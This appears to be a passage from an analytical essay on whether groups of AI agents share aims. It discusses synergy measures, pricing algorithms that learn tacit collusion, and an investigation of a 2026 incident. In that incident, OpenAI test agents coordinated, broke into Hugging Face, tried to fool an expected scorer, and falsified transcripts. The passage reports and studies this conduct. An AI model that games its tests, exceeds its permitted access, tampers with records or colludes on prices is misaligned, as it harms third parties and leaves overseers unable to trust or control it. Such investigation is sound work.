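Both results can be correct, because weak evidence from many groups can add up to strong evidence overall. Riedl pooled the *p*-values with Fisher's method, which adds up −2 ln *p* over all the groups. With no synergy, 600 groups would give a total of about 1,200, typically give or take about 50 by chance. If every group had a *p*-value of 0.2, none would be significant at the 5% level, but the total would be about 1,930.

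The pooled result still does not show which groups were coordinated, or that most of them were. It also relies on the shuffled records closely resembling those of uncoordinated groups, because a small mismatch would add up over 600 groups just as a real effect would. Such a mismatch is a serious concern in this game because all ten agents react to the same feedback, so their guesses can rise and fall together even if none of them considers the others.

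Riedl checked for this problem in several ways. After he removed steady trends over time, the typical score was still above zero in all three conditions. About a third of individual groups also passed a test for synergy in pairs of agents. But the share was lowest (18%) among groups whose agents had been told to consider the others, and highest (44%) among those with only personas. In a stricter version, which compared the groups with simple agents that search mechanically, only the groups told to consider others passed. Groups of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents found the number more often than groups of three other models Riedl tried, but they failed the pooled whole-minus-parts test (*p* = 0.66). So there is some evidence of synergy, but how much and in which groups depends on the method.

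The instructions also made no significant difference to how often GPT-4.1 groups found the number, which fits poorly with the idea that synergy helps a group reach its goal. The instruction to consider others did make the groups more organised, in that the guesses of three agents taken together helped to predict the group's next error only in that condition.

Synergy is difficult to link to success because a group stops playing when it wins. Groups that keep failing have more time to develop patterns, which could make synergy look harmful. Riedl therefore also measured synergy in the first ten rounds only. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but groups with more of both did better (*p* = 0.014). He suggests that agents must agree on the goal and contribute different things. This is plausible in a game where some must move and others stay, but the evidence comes from one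 task, and the instruction's estimated effect on success through synergy was not quite significant (*p* = 0.053).

### Why synergy is not yet an aim

Riedl and Rosas say that a system's behaviour is emergent "only if" it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. Synergy is therefore required for emergence, but it doesn't show that a system has an aim. The hallway lamp and its switches have a full bit of synergy, but nobody would say they have an aim. Riedl notes that such structure can arise in simple systems, for example when something spreads by contagion, and warns against treating it as a sign of sophisticated thought.

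The guessing game could not have revealed an unknown aim, because every agent had been told to help the group reach the number and Riedl used the distance from that number as *V*. An investigator studying a network with an unknown purpose would have to choose an outcome to measure, and might choose one that the network was not pursuing. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that theory does not determine which parts, outcome or timescale to use. They recommend justifying these choices and checking whether the result holds under different ones.

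They also distinguish detecting synergy from showing what causes it, controlling it and predicting it. We could test whether a group has an aim by disturbing the group, as Braithwaite and Nagel's idea of persistence suggests. For example, we could replace three of the ten agents with programs that always guess 20 and see whether the others lower their guesses enough to reach the target. If they do, the group is correcting for the disturbance, which a high synergy score alone would not show.

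### Forcing a seller to cut its price

Economists have used this kind of disturbance to study whether pricing programs cooperate against customers. High prices alone are poor evidence of cooperation, because a program that doesn't account for its competitors may underestimate how many customers it loses when it raises its price, and so charge too much by mistake. One early study found the largest effects for programs that had no memory of past actions, and so could not have responded to what a competitor had done.

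Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, therefore looked for a scheme that rewards high prices and punishes price cuts. They simulated two firms that set prices at the same time, period after period. Each used *Q-learning*, a method that keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from each price in each situation. After every period, the program updates one estimate:

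new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

The number α sets how quickly the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives future profit. There were 15 possible prices, and the situation was the previous period's pair of prices, so each program had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 estimates to learn. At first it chose prices at random, but it gradually shifted to the price with the highest estimate. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

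Nearly all pairs settled into stable behaviour after hundreds of thousands of periods or more, with prices usually between the competitive level and the monopoly level. In the main experiment, the firms gained on average 85% of the extra profit that perfect cooperation would have brought.

Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. After that, both programs followed the rules they had learned. In one common case, both firms had been charging about 1.78 for a product that cost 1 to make. After the cut, the other firm lowered its price by about 13%. Both prices climbed back over the next few periods, and in most cases the price war ended after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the cut reduced the overall profit of the firm that made it, typically by 3% or 4%.

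A marble in a bowl also returns after a push, so the prices' return alone would not prove much. Smaller price cuts gave better evidence. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price from 1.78 to only 1.74, both programs dropped their prices to about 1.55 in the next period before raising them again. A marble lifted slightly and released does not climb higher before it rolls back. The program forced to cut its price lowered it again as soon as it regained control, although its competitor's last price was still high. This makes sense if it had learned to expect a price war.

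The researchers also removed the conditions that make punishment possible or worthwhile. Programs without memory could not respond to a price cut, and their profits were only slightly above the competitive level. When the researchers lowered δ, the weight the programs gave to future profit, from 0.95 to 0.35, the gain fell to 16%. It rose a little at even lower values, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to a side effect on learning. These controls strongly suggest that the threat of punishment kept prices high.

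Whether the two programs shared an aim is less clear. Each was built to maximise its own firm's profit, and high prices could do that for both. A version in which one firm had lower costs is more informative. A single agent maximising total profit would shift sales towards the cheaper producer. The programs instead behaved more like two parties to a bargain, settling on prices that gave the less efficient firm a disproportionate share of the gain. As the difference in costs grew, the gain fell from 85% to 71%.

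The experiment shows that simple programs can learn such a bargain, but not how often they do so in real markets. Learning took a very long time, and the researchers could see and control everything. In a real market, an investigator may have to wait for a firm to cut its price for an unrelated reason. A competitor that matches the cut may simply be competing, so the investigator would also need to know whether prices later return to a level that competition cannot explain.

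### Language models that set prices

Language models may not need such long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024, revised August 2026) found that pricing agents based on these models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without being told to cooperate. Small changes to seemingly innocent phrases in the instructions substantially affected how high the prices went. A firm could therefore make cooperation more likely without meaning to, and results from testing one set of instructions may be a poor guide to how agents behave under another.

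Fish and colleagues also found that concern about price wars contributed to the high prices. Such a concern is easier to investigate in a language model than in a table of 3,375 numbers, because the language model writes out its plans. As with other written reasoning, an investigator could test whether a plan affects the price by removing the passage about a price war and seeing whether the agent then undercuts its competitor.

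*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) likewise looks for patterns of reward and punishment in how such agents behave. This is especially important if competing firms use the same model, because two copies might choose the same high price just by reasoning in the same way. Forcing one agent to cut its price would help distinguish this from coordination. If the other agent ignored the cut, their similar prices would be weak evidence that they were coordinating.

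Agents may also cooperate in ways that a price cut would not reveal. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), LLM agents chose how much of several products to sell, and divided the market between them. Firms might also specialise like this because each is better at making one product. To distinguish these explanations, an investigator could force one agent to start selling the other's product. If the other agent temporarily flooded the market in response, and both then returned to the old division, this would suggest that each had been staying out of the other's market to avoid retaliation.

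### Why competition law looks for an agreement

Calvano and colleagues note that competition policy typically targets only explicit agreements between competitors. Two shop owners can be punished for meeting and agreeing on a price, but usually not just for watching each other's windows and charging the same.

One reason is that parallel prices are common in competitive markets. Firms with the same costs and customers tend to charge similar amounts, so a rule against similar prices would punish many innocent firms. It is also hard to say what firms should do instead. A court cannot expect a shop owner to forget what the shop next door charges, and if it banned high prices, it would have to decide what the right price was. Firms can, however, avoid making an agreement, which is a separate act from setting a price.

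The distinction also works better if competitors find it hard to cooperate without talking. In early laboratory experiments, two people playing sellers often kept prices high without an agreement, but groups of three rarely did and groups of four or more almost never did. Some later experiments found more cooperation in groups of three or four. Calvano and colleagues' programs kept 64% of the possible extra profit with three firms and 56% with four, without communicating.

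Suppose two shops that never contact each other buy pricing programs from different suppliers and tell them to maximise profit. If the programs learn to punish each other's price cuts, customers may pay as much as if the owners had agreed on prices, but a court will find no meeting or message in which they did. Forcing one program to cut its price could reveal the punishment, but it would not show that anyone had agreed to it.

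The court could also examine whether one of the owners kept using the program after learning how it worked. Under Bant's approach to corporate intention, continued use might show that the owner intended to keep prices high, but it would not show that the two owners had agreed to.

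## What did the Hugging Face attack show about the purposes of many AI agents?

Researchers can experiment on simulated pricing programs, but after a real incident, investigators usually have only a record of what happened. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not told them to attack anyone or to work together. The agents left an unusually full record, including the messages they sent one another and the reasoning each wrote as it worked.

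### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software. An agent proves it succeeded by submitting a secret string of characters, called a *flag*. The instructions said any method other than exploiting the intended weakness would fail. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

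Some of the tasks were impossible because the intended weakness could not lead to the flag. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI said that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

On 8 July, some agents discovered that they could leave messages for each other on a shared internal service. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July, and that roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

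Within hours of the first messages, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would also check their transcripts, which record everything an agent does, and fail any agent that had obtained the flag without solving the task. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags, but hundreds of them spent days trying to fool the check they expected. Their behavior, like that of the hotel robot with a faulty map, makes sense only if we take their false belief into account.

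### How to read 70,000 messages

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On the first two, they worked with up to 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. These covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, and choosing transcripts this way can make an attack look more central than it was. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300.

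To check how complete this set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the set for the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action that produced the message in 93 cases and a likely author in six more. If the set had included the agents behind only 95% of all messages, a sample of 100 would have had at most one miss about 4% of the time. The set therefore covers nearly all the agents that wrote on this board, although some transcripts have gaps and some agents also communicated elsewhere.

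No person could read all the transcripts, since many ran to millions of tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol searched them for particular kinds of behaviour, such as helping other agents or deceiving people, and the investigators then read selected passages. METR warns that the model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent wrote a harmless-sounding description of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, the model's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators.

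The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence, falsifying entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. The forgeries the investigators noticed were small, obvious tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to find.

The agents' written reasoning may be more candid than usual. They wrote openly about deceiving the scorer and seemed to assume that it would read their actions but not their reasoning. If so, they had little reason to disguise their motives in that reasoning, though it can still leave out what drove a choice. Outsiders can check only a little of it, because OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30 excerpts word for word and no more.

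### Stolen answers or clues about the scorer?

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. In August, OpenAI similarly said that the agents had tried to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded that the agents' main purpose was to learn how the scorer worked.

Part of METR's evidence comes from the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruitment. An AI model labelled each agent with every motive that it found in the agent's reasoning:

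| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two numbers add up to 186, so at least 86 agents had both motives. When the model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other attempts for about 30%. METR did not check these labels closely and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. A record of another agent's attempt might contain a solution and also show how the scorer had judged the attempt. The sample also includes only agents that joined after the attack had begun, so it is better evidence of why agents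 joined than of why the attack began.

The agents' actions are better evidence for METR's reading. They could already produce the flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. Some warned newcomers not to look at their own flags, because they thought the scorer would disqualify an agent whose transcript showed the flag too early. An agent that only wanted the answer would have looked at its flag. These actions show that the agents were worried about the scoring, but they don't show what each agent hoped to find at Hugging Face.

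OpenAI classifies the behaviour as *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Fooling a scorer is also reward hacking, so the two accounts disagree only about how the agents hoped to pass. That difference matters for preventing another attack, because hiding the answers would do little to stop agents that were looking for the scorer.

### When did the agents decide to attack?

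On the morning of 9 July, an agent called PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone had access. The next day, another agent found working login details and shared them. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a weakness that exposed private data. A second agent confirmed the discovery, and a third announced that it was dropping its own project to work on Hugging Face. Within hours, the share of agents on the board that had joined the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

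The agents seem to have made hundreds of separate decisions to join the attack, close together because they were reading the same news. METR describes no vote or general order to attack. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, but gave two reasons to continue: "task impossible, peers doing it". Each agent that joined therefore made it easier for the next one to justify joining. A few held back, including one that called the activity malicious and refused to take part.

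The commitment point, after which a large attack was overwhelmingly likely, is harder to date. The discovery on 11 July is one candidate. But many persistent agents were already looking for a way in, and if the agent that found one had failed, another might have succeeded. We could find out whether an attack was already that likely only by restarting the whole system many times from, say, the evening of 10 July and counting how often one followed.

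The timing of individual steps is also uncertain, because the transcripts recorded when each agent started and stopped but not when it took each action. The investigators estimated the missing times from clock readings that agents happened to see. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the typical error was 12 seconds, but where clock readings were sparse, an estimate could be off by hours. The estimates are accurate enough to show the rush on 11 July, but not always to show which of two agents acted first.

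The agents did settle some narrower questions together. One asked the others for consent to email the owner of a dataset. Another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a person, so the first agent dropped it. In another case, an agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came. It had followed the procedure, but the others hardly had time to read the message.

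The end of the attack does not show a group decision either. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside their control shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

### Was one agent behind it?

PHASEONE10841 had started the main message board with a plea for help. About ten hours later, it handed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. This successor sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to it.

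METR found that the successor was not one of the attack's main coordinators, although someone who read only its messages might think it had originated the attack. PHASEONE10841 had prompted the search for access, a different agent had found it, and others then divided up the work. The successor sent some assignments in the hope that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs it had to exploit. It seemed to lose interest when agents found no connection, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

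PHASEONE10841 did not plan what followed either. It did not seem to realise how much it had influenced the other agents, and thought that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. Only a quarter of the agents in the busiest hour cited an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining, which also makes a single commander unlikely.

The coordinators may still have been important. GPT-5.6 Sol picked out 11 agents as the most important coordinators of the attack. All of them had stopped by early 12 July, and the attack faded. But many of the other agents stopped too, so this isn't good evidence that the attack depended on the coordinators.

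### Did the group have an aim of its own?

The simplest explanation is that each agent wanted to pass its test and they all faced the same obstacle. Agents that run on the same model and have similar tasks often act alike even if they never communicate. One agent on the message board set up a mailbox for replies, which nobody used. The next day, another agent apparently had the same idea independently, and some hours later a third deliberately copied it. Similar behaviour can therefore come from the agents' shared training or from their influence on each other.

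The best evidence for something more is that agents took risks for one another. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances but might give the others information about the scorer. An agent called KAM1196A promised to take part in one, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that the result could save hundreds of others. KAM1196A wrote that its gut said not to throw away its remaining budget, but concluded that it should honour the commitment. The investigators could not confirm that it took part.

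These sacrifices were often smaller than they look. Many volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they had already seen their flags and believed they would fail anyway. By contrast, an agent that had invented one type of experiment cancelled its own attempt after estimating that the risk to its score outweighed the benefit. The agents seem to have given some weight to the success of others, but not always enough to risk their own good chance of success.

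Training may explain why the agents helped at all. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. When the company reviewed earlier training, it found that agents had sometimes learned to communicate through improvised channels, and that training had reinforced this. The more serious cases became more common during one training run. The agents may therefore have had the habit of helping before the message board existed. Their helpfulness alone is poor evidence that the group created a new aim, although the group could still have had a shared one, since bees also bring inherited habits to a swarm.

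OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". This is true of their methods, but an agent can break the rules of a test even when its only goal is to pass the test.

In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) calls the group of agents "the Board", as distinct from the message board they used, and considers it more than a collection of separate acts but less than a corporate agent. In his view, the agents created conventions and commitments together, which then constrained them as if imposed from above. KAM1196A, for example, wrote that it should obey the collective. The Board also outlasted individual agents, since others took over their projects. But it lacked the stable membership and unified procedure for making decisions that a corporate agent would have.

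His title comes from an ancient Jewish story in which 200 angels swear an oath on Mount Hermon to carry out a forbidden plan together. Grinbaum finds no such founding act among the AI agents, but expects people to add one when they retell what happened. They might choose PHASEONE10841's plea for help, even though agents had already set up another, less popular board. Within days, press reports had begun to simplify events, describing many agents as a "swarm" and temporary coordinators as leaders.

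This is a useful warning about sentences such as "the Board decided to attack", which replace hundreds of decisions with one. But Grinbaum's evidence shows more clearly that the group had authority over its members than that it had an aim. He compares the Board to a queue, which constrains the people who create it, but a queue has no aim. He also relies on excerpts that METR selected with the help of AI, and acknowledges that they may not be representative.

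The published evidence best supports a position between these readings. Many agents shared the aim of fooling the scorer and organised themselves to pursue it, unlike people who each run for shelter when it rains. But the evidence can be explained without assuming that the group wanted anything its members did not already want.

### Which tests could still be run?

An investigator could look for a shared aim by testing whether a model of a single agent predicts the group's behavior, whether the group carries information that no member has alone (synergy), or whether the group corrects for disturbances. The public reports contain only totals, graphs and excerpts, which are not enough for the first two tests. Someone with the full logs could compare the synergy in them with the synergy in shuffled copies, as long as the shuffling didn't change when important news reached the agents.

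The logs also contain accidental disturbances. Once, a file that a small team needed disappeared, and the agent responsible for it did not respond. A teammate looked up how long others had waited in similar situations, announced a countdown and then restored the file from its own copy. The first agent later returned and thanked the teammate. We would expect this kind of persistence from a team with a shared goal, but METR chose the example because it went well. An investigator would need to collect every such disturbance and count how often the team recovered.

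Other questions would need new experiments in a sealed simulation. Researchers could separate the two motives for the attack by putting worked solutions in one place and a description of the scorer in another, then seeing which the agents looked for. To test whether agents cared about the group's success, they could give some agents easy tasks and others impossible ones, and see whether those with easy tasks still took risks to help the others. They could also remove the coordinators in some runs and the same number of ordinary agents in others, and compare the results.

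The investigators could not test any of this on the research model, because METR had no access to it and OpenAI had withdrawn it even from its own researchers. Another model might behave differently, especially if its training had not encouraged collaboration. OpenAI did create a new test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standing instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. The behaviour therefore depends heavily on the setting, but this comparison does not separate what a group does from what its members would do alone.

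The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations of such incidents to determine whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It would also help to know when the agents would have stopped. An agent whose only goal is to pass its test has no reason to continue an attack once it has a reliable way to pass. The agents at Hugging Face never concluded that they had found one, so nobody could observe what they would have done after that point.
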